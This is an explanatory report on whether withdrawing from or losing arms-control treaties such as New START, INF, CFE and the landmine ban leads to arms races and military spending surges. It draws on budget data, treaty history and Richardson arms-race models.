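# Do Arms Races and Spending Surges Follow the End of Arms-Control Treaties? Evidence from Conventional Forces, Nuclear Weapons and Military AI

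## What do arms-control treaties limit, and how do they come to an end?

Arms-control agreements limit, ban or make visible some part of states' military forces. The modern treaties began with the naval agreements of the 1920s and include the nuclear agreements of the Cold War and more recent bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Many of them have ended or lost members. New START, the last treaty that capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. That same winter, five European states left the landmine ban, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

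Critics of leaving arms-control treaties often warn that an arms race and a surge in military spending will follow. When the United States prepared to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, opponents feared it would start another arms race (*The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, 2002). The same worry now extends to military uses of artificial intelligence, which no dedicated binding treaty limits.

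An arms race, in the strict sense, is a competitive build-up in which each side acquires weapons in response to the other. Two neighbours that both buy more tanks are not in an arms race if one fears a third country and the other wants to keep a factory open. The claim that one state's build-up causes its rival's is called action-reaction. The underlying idea is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. For example, a state might build missile defences only to protect its cities. Its rival, less sure that its own missiles would get through, might then build more of them, leaving the first state facing a larger arsenal.

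Arms-control treaties are partly an attempt to save money. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, notes that limits spare both sides the expense of weapons that would leave neither stronger, because the other would have bought the same. A widely used definition, which appears in the US Congressional Research Service's catalogue *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), includes among the aims of arms control a reduction in "the political and economic costs of being prepared" for war.

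### Numbers, bans and transparency

Some treaties limit the number of weapons each side may have. New START, between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not deployed. Each missile counted for the number of warheads on it, but each bomber counted for only one, although it could carry 16 to 20, according to *New START at a Glance*, an explainer by the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group. Warheads in storage did not count, so either side could keep a reserve and, once free of the cap, add it to missiles and bombers already in service, which specialists call uploading.

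Other treaties ban a type of weapon. According to the US Department of Justice (2009), the ABM Treaty barred the development, testing and deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The landmine ban prohibits members from making, using, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines. A state that leaves a ban may have few or none of the banned weapons, so its first purchases can be a large percentage increase even if they cost little.

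Transparency agreements give each side information about the other's forces but do not limit weapons. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, for example, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. When such a treaty ends, each side knows less about the other, but no limits on weapons are lifted. Many treaties combine transparency with limits, because a limit is of little use if nobody can check compliance. This checking is called verification and includes inspections, data exchanges and satellite observation. New START allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it.

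Lippert also distinguishes adversarial treaties from universal ones. An adversarial treaty is a contract between rivals about the balance between them, so it makes sense for one party to leave if the other cheats. A universal treaty, such as the landmine ban, is meant to establish a norm for everyone, whatever the military balance, so leaving it in response to another country's conduct is harder to justify by the treaty's own logic. Russia never joined the landmine ban, so the exits of 2025 and 2026 did not change Russia's obligations.

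A treaty limit is binding only if it is lower than what a state would otherwise build, and some limits are not. The Congressional Research Service says that Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to significantly change its planned nuclear forces. Removing a limit that is higher than what a state plans to build should change little, at least until those plans change.

### Five ways to erode, and the exit clause

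Treaty erosion is the weakening of a treaty by violation, suspension, withdrawal, expiry or loss of relevance. A member violates a treaty when it breaks the terms without leaving. The United States accused Russia of violating both the INF and Open Skies treaties before withdrawing from them. If the INF accusation was right, Russia's build-up of missiles banned by that treaty began while it was still in force.

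A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out its obligations but remains a party. On 21 February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, although the treaty provides only for withdrawal. It based its legal case partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which concerns a fundamental change of circumstances. Abramson reports that when Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine ban, the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

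A state withdraws from a treaty by formally leaving under its exit clause, after giving the required notice. Withdrawal attracts the most attention, but it is not the usual way treaties end. According to *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, the ABM and INF treaties were the only nuclear arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow to end by withdrawal; the others expired or never entered into force. New START has since expired too. It had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021.

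A treaty can also outlast the conditions it was written for. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, balanced the tanks and aircraft of NATO against those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty entered into force.

Exit clauses in nuclear treaties mostly derive from one formula. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 let a party leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interest" (recorded in Hansard 1963, the British parliamentary record). Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the exit article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to that text, and the ABM Treaty and New START use nearly the same words. The phrase "if it decides" is important because no court or other member has to agree. The legal scholar Egon Schwelb accepted,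 in a passage that appears in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, that each state judges for itself whether the condition holds, though he insisted that it must do so in good faith. In practice, the clause requires a notice period and, in later versions such as New START's, a written statement of reasons.

States can leave arms-control treaties at short notice. New START required three months, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days according to the US Department of State's text, and the landmine and cluster-munition bans require six months. Unusually, those two bans also delay a withdrawal if the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, and it then takes effect only when the conflict is over. This condition prevented Ukraine from withdrawing in the ordinary way. Designing a missile or building a submarine takes years, so weapons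 that appear soon after a state leaves a treaty probably come from programmes that began before it left.

### The exits from 1936 to 2026

| Treaty | What it limited | Who left | Notice or announcement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties | Size and tonnage of warships | Japan | 29 December 1934 (Washington treaty) | 31 December 1936, when both treaties ended |
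| SALT II (1979) | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | United States | 27 May 1986 | Never in force; US forces passed its limits in November 1986 |
| ABM (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| CFE (1990) | Tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | Russia | July 2007 (suspension); June 2023 (withdrawal) | 12 December 2007; 7 November 2023 |
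| INF (1987) | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Open Skies (1992) | No weapons; allowed observation flights | United States; Russia | 22 May 2020; June 2021 | 22 November 2020; 18 December 2021 |
| Cluster-munition ban (2008) | All cluster munitions, as the treaty defines them | Lithuania | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Anti-personnel mines | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania; Finland; Poland | 27 June 2025; 10 July 2025; 20 August 2025 | 27 December 2025; 10 January 2026; 20 February 2026 |
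| New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | Russia suspended it; it then expired for both sides | 21 February 2023 (suspension) | 5 February 2026 (expiry) |

SALT II fits none of the five forms neatly. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and both superpowers observed its limits as a political commitment until the United States abandoned that commitment.

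For several of these treaties, the result of a before-and-after comparison can depend on which date is chosen as the treaty's end. If New START is dated as ending in 2026, the three years after Russia's suspension count as years under the treaty. The caps still formally applied in those years, but Russia had stopped implementing the treaty. For the CFE Treaty, the gap between suspension and withdrawal is almost sixteen years.

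The end of a treaty and a rise in spending can also have a common cause, such as a nearby war. Poland's withdrawal notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) cites Russia's war against Ukraine and a "military asymmetry" that hostile states might exploit. Lithuania gave similar reasons for leaving the cluster-munition ban (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024). These stated reasons are not proof, because governments have an interest in presenting an exit as forced on them. But a war next door would push a state to spend more even if it had never signed either treaty.

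### How to measure military spending

Military spending is usually measured using the definition in *Sources and methods*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It covers the armed forces, defence ministries and other agencies engaged in defence projects, military space activities, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. It includes pay and pensions, operations, equipment purchases, research, bases, and military aid, which is assigned to the donor. It excludes civil defence, veterans' benefits and the destruction of weapons. When a state scraps missiles under a treaty, SIPRI's figures therefore reflect the savings on upkeep but not the cost of scrapping them.

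Comparisons of military spending over time need figures in real terms, that is, adjusted for inflation. SIPRI (2026) estimates that Iran's military spending rose in its own currency in 2025 but fell by 5.6 per cent in real terms, because prices rose by 42 per cent. Military burden, which is military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), measures how heavily the armed forces weigh on an economy. China's spending grew by 62 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but its burden stayed at about 1.7 per cent because the economy also grew. Whether that is a surge depends on the measure, though a steady burden would do little to reassure a rival worried about the number of Chinese ships.

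Military spending can be measured at several stages, and the amounts can differ widely. In the United States, the president requests a sum, Congress appropriates one (which gives legal authority to commit it), and the Department of Defense then pays the bills, often over several years. Congress appropriated $127 billion to the department for Ukraine-related support between 2022 and 2025, but SIPRI found that only $65.1 billion had been spent by the end of 2025. A budget request made in the month of a treaty exit is therefore evidence of what a government intends to spend, or perhaps wants to be seen as intending to spend, rather than of actual spending. SIPRI's figures for the latest years are based on budgets or revised estimates, and later editions often change them.

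These data begin in 1949, too late to cover the naval treaties, and the institute warns that spending is an input that does not translate directly into military capability. The database gives national totals without dividing them by weapon. For Russia, even the national budget adds little detail, because about 79 per cent of its National Defence chapter was classified in 2025. Counts of missiles and launchers therefore have to be used instead.

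### Three claims in one

The claim that leaving a treaty leads to an arms race and a spending surge combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The broadest is that total military expenditure rises. This is the easiest to check but perhaps the least informative, because totals also depend on wars, pay, aid and economic growth. The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, out of a world total of $2,887 billion. Its programme for the Columbia-class submarine, which carries nuclear missiles of the kind New START limited, received $9.9 billion. Doubling that programme's funding would add about 1 per cent to the American total. That total fell by 7.5 per cent in the same year, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the Department of Defense, and a fall that large would have hidden the increase.

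A narrower claim is that spending rises on the type of weapon the treaty used to limit. Testing this requires budget lines for particular programmes or, where budgets are secret, the number of weapons deployed. Spending and deployments may not move together, because a country can quickly enlarge its deployed force by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles. A government can also pay for a newly permitted weapon by cutting something else, so that spending on that weapon rises but total spending does not.

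The third claim, that rivals respond to each other, is the only one that describes an arms race. A simultaneous rise in two rivals' spending does not establish it, because a common cause would produce the same pattern. Better evidence would show that a rival changed its plans after the exit, that it did so in response to the weapons the exit made possible, and that it would not have made the change anyway.

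## How could leaving a treaty make states spend more, or less?

The end of a treaty raises military spending only if somebody asks for more money because the treaty has gone and somebody else grants it. This can happen in several ways. A banned weapon becomes legal, or the rival's forces become harder to see. The exit itself can look hostile. The rival may respond to whatever the departing state then deploys, and armed services may get programmes they have wanted for years. These mechanisms work at very different speeds, and some move money within a budget without enlarging it. Treaties can also cost money while they last, so leaving one could reduce spending.

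### A banned weapon becomes legal

In the simplest case, a government wants a weapon, leaves the treaty that forbids it, and buys it. This raises spending only if the treaty was the obstacle. If the weapon does not work yet, or no commander has a use for it, leaving the treaty changes little. The money must also be added to the budget rather than taken from another programme.

Some of the extra spending can begin before a state leaves a treaty. The INF Treaty, for example, allowed governments to fund research into the missiles it banned. Arbatov (2018) noted in *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty*, written before Washington gave notice of withdrawal, that the Trump administration's first defence budget included such research.

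Most of the spending comes long after a treaty ends. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimated what the Pentagon would pay if New START ended and the United States expanded its strategic nuclear forces to the limits of three earlier treaties.

| Deployed warheads | How the United States would get there | One-time cost | Extra cost per year |
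|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700–2,200 (Moscow Treaty, 2002) | Existing plans | None | None |
| 3,000–3,500 (START II, 1993) | Upload warheads to missiles | $0.1 billion | None |
| 3,000–3,500 (START II, 1993) | Buy more missiles, submarines and bombers | $114–172 billion | $3–8 billion |
| 6,000 (START I, 1991) | Load missiles heavily and buy some more | $88–149 billion | $4–10 billion |
| 6,000 (START I, 1991) | Keep loads light and buy many more | $410–439 billion | $24–28 billion |

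The first row shows no cost because the United States already had 1,962 warheads when counting the weapons that bombers actually carry. The sums are in 2020 dollars and leave out development and any new warheads, so the larger expansions would cost more than the table shows. The Office expected no additional missiles or submarines before the late 2030s or early 2040s, and thought that faster production would hardly shorten the wait. A surge within two or three years of New START's end therefore could not consist mainly of extra submarines, though simpler weapons adapted from existing ones could come sooner.

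The table also shows that a state can deploy many more warheads without spending much more. The United States could roughly double its deployed warheads for about $100 million, or 0.01% of its military spending in 2025.

### Planning without inspections

Inspections and data exchanges reduce a state's uncertainty about its rival's forces. When they stop, that uncertainty grows, and a state preparing for the worst case needs more weapons even if its rival has added none. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two early theorists of arms control, described this mechanism in a passage quoted in CNA's *Nuclear Arms Control Without a Treaty* (2019): without reliable evidence, each side "may feel obligated to err on the 'safe' side". Each side tends to overestimate because it would rather waste money than risk losing a war.

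A hypothetical state plans to match the highest number of warheads its rival could plausibly have. The rival has 1,550 and adds none. The state's analysts can be wrong by 50 with inspections and by 300 without them.

- Target with inspections: 1,550 + 50 = 1,600
- Target without inspections: 1,550 + 300 = 1,850
- Increase: 250 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 16 per cent

The state now wants 250 more warheads although its rival has built nothing. Their cost depends on where they come from. If they are in storage, the upload figure in the table suggests a cost of well under $100 million. If factories have to make them, the total is $3.75–5 billion, based on the price of $15–20 million per warhead that Defense News' *CBO* (2020) gives from the same budget study. A 16 per cent rise in warheads might therefore not be noticeable in the national spending total.

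If the rival plans in the same way, it will see 1,850 real warheads, add 300 to allow for error and aim for 2,150. By then both sides are actually building up. Richardson's equations, covered in the next section, describe when such exchanges level off and when they keep escalating.

Whether the state in this example spends more depends on its planning rule. A state that plans only for enough of its submarines to survive an attack has little reason to respond to another 250 enemy warheads. The Pentagon took roughly that view soon after New START took effect. In a passage that the Congressional Budget Office quotes, it concluded that Russia could not gain "a militarily significant advantage by any plausible expansion" of its long-range nuclear forces, mainly because American missile submarines at sea would survive.

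Historical evidence suggests that planners overestimate a rival's forces when they cannot see them. In the late 1950s many American analysts believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, while the few officials with access to spy-plane photographs were confident that none existed. A former Soviet adviser quoted by CNA recalled that intelligence reports to the leadership leaned towards the maximum threat because overestimating was considered safer. In both cases, the rivals had never had intrusive inspections. It is less certain whether planners start overestimating again when years of inspections end, and the evidence is mostly predictions. General Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2010 that without New START he would have to use "worst case analyses". Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the treaty talks, told Dumbacher (2026,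 *Nukes Without Limits*) that he expected commanders to "probably ask for more stuff". Both men had reasons to defend the treaty.

This mechanism should also start at a different date from the others. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia's suspension ended the data exchanges in 2023. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has since relied on satellites and other national means of monitoring. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, the State Department detected no Russian breakout from the main limits, but three annual reports in a row could not confirm that Russia was complying with the warhead limit. Worst-case planning could therefore have begun three to six years before the treaty expired. It would probably have grown slowly, because what inspectors learned in 2019 was still useful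 in 2020.

When a treaty ends, a government may spend money on monitoring other states rather than on weapons. The Congressional Budget Office thought that the United States might want more satellites if inspections ended, and noted that two recent missile-warning satellites had cost an average of $1.1 billion each. Total spending does not rise, however, if the money for monitoring is diverted from other work. There was a smaller precedent when START I expired in December 2009 and inspections lapsed. A year later, five former Republican secretaries of state wrote that the government was filling the gaps with resources from other security tasks, in an article that Alexander placed in the Senate record (*New START Treaty*, 2010).

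### The exit as a hostile signal

Leaving a treaty may persuade a rival that the departing state means to compete, regardless of what that state has built so far. The exit affects spending in this way only if the rival learns something new from it. By February 2026, for example, NATO governments had learned far more about Russian intentions from the invasion of Ukraine than they could from the expiry of New START.

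What officials say at the time also matters. In 2020 the American arms-control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion" (Arms Control Association, *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension*). Officials in Moscow could take that as warning of an arms race before either side had deployed more missiles. A government that leaves a treaty but promises to observe its limits gives the opposite impression, if its rival believes the promise.

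Some governments threaten to leave a treaty to get a better agreement. Rovner (2020), in *Has the United States Abandoned Arms Control?*, argued that this backfired for the Trump administration because its insistence that everything was open to renegotiation made its promises hard to believe. As evidence, he noted that Russia and China kept modernising their arsenals and Iran enriched more uranium. This supports his argument that the threats failed to win concessions, but it does not show that the exits made Russia and China spend faster than they had already planned.

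Alarm about a state's intentions should raise spending on much that the treaty never covered, such as ammunition and air defence, because the alarm extends beyond one type of weapon. The increase should appear in the first or second annual budget after the exit is announced, which may be well before it takes legal effect. Arbatov thought something like this would follow the end of the INF Treaty, with Washington persuading the world that Russia was to blame and NATO then raising its defence spending.

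### The rival answers a new deployment

Leaving a treaty can raise a rival's spending when the departing state deploys a weapon the treaty had prevented and the rival pays to match or counter it. This happens only if the weapon threatens something the rival cannot already protect and the rival can afford a response. In Arbatov's scenario for the end of the INF Treaty, the United States would place missiles in Poland, the Baltic states and Romania, within range of targets beyond the Urals, and Moscow would have to spend heavily on protecting its nuclear forces and command systems. He added that this would happen while a weak economy was already forcing Russia to cut defence spending.

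A state can respond to a rival's new weapons by buying a different kind of weapon, and without raising its total military spending. In 1977 the analysts Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis estimated that American cruise missiles would force the Soviet Union to spend $10–15 billion modernising its air defences. They saw this as an advantage because they believed the money would otherwise go to offensive weapons (passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Rovner reports more recent historical research suggesting that American governments used arms-control diplomacy itself to push Moscow into extravagant countermeasures.

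How quickly a rival can respond depends on the weapon. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, calculated that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. A rival that responds by loading more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers could act about as quickly. A response that requires a new missile would take a decade or more, although the rival can start paying for it as soon as the other side's plans are public.

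Analysts disagree about how reliably rivals react to each other's decisions on arms. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told Dumbacher that she did not understand how the United States could raise its numbers without Russia and China raising theirs. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research group that supports nuclear modernisation, calls it a myth that other countries show restraint when the United States does. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* gives figures that support that view. Since 2010, Russia's nuclear-capable systems have grown by 22 per cent on average and China's intercontinental missiles by 88 per cent, while American intercontinental missiles have fallen by 11 per cent and submarine-launched missiles by 17 per cent.

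These figures count against the view that Russia and China build only in response to American missile numbers. They do not show what would happen if American numbers rose, because those numbers did not rise in this period. Russia may also have been responding to things the figures leave out, such as American missile defences, which New START did not limit. When Russia signed the treaty, it declared that a build-up of those defences could justify withdrawal.

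### Programmes that were already waiting

Armed services and manufacturers often want a weapon long before the treaty that blocks it ends, perhaps to replace an ageing system or keep a design team employed. While the treaty lasts, a finance ministry or a sceptical legislator can reject the proposal by citing the treaty, but afterwards they have to argue about cost and usefulness. Spending can therefore rise without any new threat. Because the plans already exist, governments can fund them within a single budget year of the exit, or even before it. For example, Congress had set aside $62 million to reopen missile tubes on American submarines before New START expired, according to Dumbacher.

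This is hard to distinguish from a government finding a new use for a banned weapon once it becomes legal, because the purchase looks the same. The two cases differ in who asked for the weapon and when.

The armed services do not always want more weapons, though. Elliott thought the Pentagon would be wary of adding warheads if the work competed with the submarines, missiles and bombers already on order.

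### Limits that do not bind, and treaties that cost money

Removing a treaty limit has no effect on a state that the limit was not constraining. When New START took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, against limits of 1,550 and 700. The United States declared 1,800 and 883. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, counts this against the treaty because only the United States had to reduce. Lifting the caps in 2011 would have let the United States keep more weapons but made almost no immediate difference to Russia. By 2019, however, CNA judged that Russia had the capacity to expand significantly, so the limits could have begun to constrain Russia too.

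The European limits on conventional forces came to constrain states even less. *Under the gun*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes how governments cut their armies far below the CFE ceilings after the Cold War. The treaty's inspections would still have been useful, so even a state that loses nothing when the ceilings end may have to plan with less information about other countries' forces.

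Some treaties add to spending because governments develop weapons as bargaining chips, to be traded away in negotiations. Scoville (1977), in *Meaningful Arms Control*, complained that bargaining had become the most effective justification for a weapon, particularly once its military value was in doubt. *The bargaining chip theory*, written for The Christian Science Monitor by a veteran of SALT, the American–Soviet talks of the 1970s, reports that supporters had at some time described virtually every strategic programme of that decade as a chip. The United States deployed all of them in quantity, with the one significant exception of missile defence. The American Pershing II missile offers better support for the idea, since the European Council on Foreign Relations argues that Moscow agreed to scrap its own intermediate-range missiles only because it feared this one. NATO still had to pay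 for the missile before it could trade it. A government that leaves a treaty in the hope of a better one may want new chips, so leaving does not necessarily end this spending.

Limits can also shift spending to weapons they don't cover. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the construction of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, and both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. Each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972, according to a speaker in *Reflections The SALT Process*. The INF Treaty covered only land-based missiles, and Russia put cruise missiles with a range of about 2,500 kilometres on small warships. If a state has turned to a more expensive weapon because a treaty banned the cheaper one, leaving the treaty could save it money.

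Leaving a treaty also ends the cost of complying with it, because the state no longer has to host inspectors, prepare data or convert launchers. The savings are probably small compared with the cost of even one extra satellite. Cutting the offices that do this work also makes a later treaty harder to carry out. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) warns that funding cuts at the State Department and two other American agencies leave less capacity to carry out a successor to New START.

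### The price of ratifying New START

The best-documented way in which a treaty raises spending is through the votes needed to ratify it. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that presidents with a reputation as doves have to buy some of those votes with military spending elsewhere. In their formal model, each American politician judges military effort by

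U = (1 − m) + γ × m ÷ (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that the United States gives to its military and f is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the American share of some contested international good, multiplied by γ, the value the politician puts on that good. Hawks have a high γ.

Most senators in the model cannot tell whether the rival will comply with the treaty. A very dovish president might want the cuts even if the rival were going to cheat, so the president's assurances do little to persuade them. A hawkish senator with access to the intelligence can vouch for the treaty more credibly, and can demand more military effort elsewhere in return. If the treaty cuts military effort by ten units and the senator will accept a net cut of only four, the president must add six units in areas the treaty does not cover.

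Republican presidents conceded little extra defence spending to win support for arms-control treaties. Richard Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber when the Joint Chiefs asked for more modern forces during SALT I, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration had promised what it was "determined to do anyway". Jimmy Carter conceded more without getting SALT II ratified. Senator Sam Nunn wanted real increases in defence spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year in exchange for supporting the treaty, while Carter had proposed 3 per cent. Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Within weeks, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

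New START followed the same pattern in 2010, with much larger sums. When Barack Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May, he also sent a ten-year plan worth more than $180 billion. The plan gave $80 billion to nuclear warheads and their laboratories and factories, and well over $100 billion to missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Chump Change*. In November, after talks with the Republican senator Jon Kyl, Obama offered another $4.1 billion over five years, raising the warhead part to about $85 billion, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Kyl still withdrew his support. In December four other senators, two from each party, wrote to Obama that they backed the treaty and asked him to request the money. Obama agreed on 20 December, and the Senate approved the treaty that week by 71 votes to 26.

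Under the year-by-year plan that Alexander put in the Senate record, the annual budget for the warhead complex was to rise by about half, from $6.4 billion in 2010 to between $9.4 and $9.8 billion in 2020. The budgets for the ten years from 2011 add up to $85–86 billion. Keeping the budget at its 2010 level would have cost $64 billion over the same period, so $21–22 billion of the total was new money, before adjusting for inflation.

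Not all of that money was added to win votes. Obama accepted that the nuclear weapons complex needed modernising, though he described the sums as more than he would have preferred. His defence secretary, Robert Gates, thought that a smaller stockpile would be credible only with either modernisation or nuclear tests. The $4.1 billion added during the bargaining is the part most clearly attributable to it. Kyl (2011), in *New START Treaty*, told the Senate that the modernisation money and missile defence were "closely tied" to its support for the treaty. In *New START Ratification*, Kristensen, a critic of the spending, accused a handful of senators of extorting billions for pet projects. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recalls that Linton Brooks, a former head of the warhead agency, said he would "have killed for" its new budget.

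Programmes of this kind continue after the treaty that helped secure their funding ends. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that existing American nuclear plans will cost $946 billion over ten years, including an allowance for overruns. New START was still in force at the time of the estimate, so its expiry in 2026 cannot have caused this planned spending. Much of the money would have been needed anyway because the weapons were old.

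### Telling the causes apart

Several of these mechanisms can produce the same rise in a budget. Programme documents help to tell them apart, especially if they show when a military service first asked for a weapon and why. For states with secret budgets, researchers have to rely on the type of weapon and the date of its first test.

| Mechanism | Sign that it is at work | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
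| A banned weapon becomes legal | New money for exactly the banned type, with a military requirement written around the time of exit | The state buys none, or pays by cutting something else |
| Planning without inspections | Published estimates of the rival's forces widen, and force targets or satellite budgets rise while the rival's forces stay the same | Estimates widen but targets do not move |
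| Hostile signal | The rival revises its budget soon after the announcement, across many types of weapon and before any deployment | The rival's plans were already rising at the same rate |
| Reply to a deployment | The rival funds a specific counter to the new weapon, after learning of it | The counter was in development before the exit |
| Waiting programme | Requests for the weapon date from years before the exit and cite no new threat | The service itself opposes the purchase |
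| Limit did not bind | Forces stay below the old ceiling after it has gone | Forces pass the ceiling soon afterwards |
| Treaty had raised spending | Increases date from negotiation or ratification, in areas the treaty left free | The same programmes were in the budget before talks began |

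## What do models of arms races predict when a limit is removed?

Two rivals that respond to each other's arms build-ups may reach a level where both stop, or they may keep building. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began looking for the condition that determines which happens while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the role of Richardson's two equations in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

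### Richardson's equations

If x and y are the arms of two rival states, then

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = ax − my + g

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a state's arms grow. The term ay is the state's reaction to its rival, which makes it build faster the more arms the rival has. The term mx is the burden of cost, which slows growth more as the state's own forces get larger. The last term, g, is a standing grievance, meaning any hostility or ambition that would keep the state arming even if the rival had no arms. Richardson gave each country its own values, but this section uses equal values to simplify the arithmetic. He also left open what x and y measure. Here they are an index of yearly spending on the weapons that a treaty limits, not of total military spending.

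Suppose a = 0.3, m = 0.5 and g = 10, with time in years. Each state then aims to spend 20, plus 60 per cent of what its rival spends. If both spend 50, both are on target and spending stays there. The general formula for this resting point is g ÷ (m − a), which here gives 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50.

Suppose a treaty caps both states at 40. With its rival at 40, each state would like to spend 44, so the cap binds. When the treaty ends, both states raise their spending towards 50. The gap to 50 shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.2t), so half of it closes in about 3.5 years. A cap of 60 would have made no difference, because both states would have spent 50 anyway.

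Most of this rise from 40 to 50 comes from the two states reacting to each other. If only one state left the cap and its rival stayed at 40, the departing state would stop at 44, so the other six points come from reaction. An increase can therefore be mostly action-reaction and still level off soon.

Leaving the treaty may also make the two states more hostile. If the grievance term g rises from 10 to 12 for both states, the resting point moves to 60. If it rises for only one state, that state settles at about 56 and its rival at about 54, even though the rival's grievance has not changed.

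If a is larger than m, there is no resting point, because cost is too weak to stop each side from responding to the other's increases. The table shows what happens in each case after a cap of 40 ends. The last case uses a = 0.6.

| After the cap of 40 ends | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 42 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| Grievance rises to 12 on both sides | 44 | 49 | 57 | 60 |
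| Reaction is stronger than cost | 55 | 89 | 281 | None |

The first two cases are one-time releases, in which the yearly increases get smaller, while the last is a self-feeding spiral, in which they get larger. In practice a spiral has to stop somewhere, and Smith mentions war and bankruptcy as possible ends. A few years of spending data may be enough to tell a release from a spiral, though a worsening war could also make the yearly increases grow.

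In this model, ending a treaty turns a release into a spiral only if it also changes a or m. If a was already above m, the two states were prone to spiral and the cap was preventing it. Either value can also change for reasons unrelated to any treaty. Smith points out that m could stand for economic fatigue, the speed at which a state adjusts to a target, or bureaucratic inertia. If it stands for fatigue, an economic boom might lower it enough to start a spiral.

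### A third rival and slow reactions

Smith also notes that three countries can form an unstable group even if every pair among them is stable. If a third state with the same values joins the example above, and each state reacts to both of the others, the combined reaction is 0.6. That exceeds the 0.5 restraint from cost, so all three arm without limit. If a treaty held two of them at 40, the third would stop at 68.

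A treaty between two states could thus restrain an arms race among three, and its end could do more damage than the rivalry between its two members would suggest. New START is the obvious candidate, because it limited the United States and Russia but not China. However, the example assumes that each state arms equally against the other two, which probably overstates how much Russia and China arm against each other.

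In Richardson's model, states react at once, but real states need time to gather intelligence, pass budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, have each state respond to both sides' earlier levels of arms. They found that with a long enough delay, any small difference between the two sides sets off swings that keep growing, even when cost outweighs reaction. With the values used here, their formula puts the threshold for this delay at just under two years, which is short compared with the time it takes to build a submarine.

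That result holds only if each state responds to its own costs as late as it responds to its rival. If a state responds to its costs immediately and only news of the rival is late, the pair stays stable however long the delay, provided m exceeds a. Losing inspections delays only news of the rival, so by itself it should not produce such swings.

### Exit as a choice

Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory assumes instead that governments choose whether to arm and expect their rivals to choose too.

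The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest such game. In one version, a state scores 4 if it arms and its rival does not, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both arm, and 0 if only the rival arms. Each state scores higher by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm and score 1 when they could have scored 3. If the game is played only once, neither state can rely on the other's promise to hold back.

If the game continues year after year, each state can threaten to arm in return. A state that breaks the agreement then gains one point in the first year and loses two in every year after that. The state does better by keeping the agreement if it values next year at least a third as much as this one. If the rival takes two years to notice the breach, this threshold rises to about 58 per cent. Inspections help because they shorten this delay.

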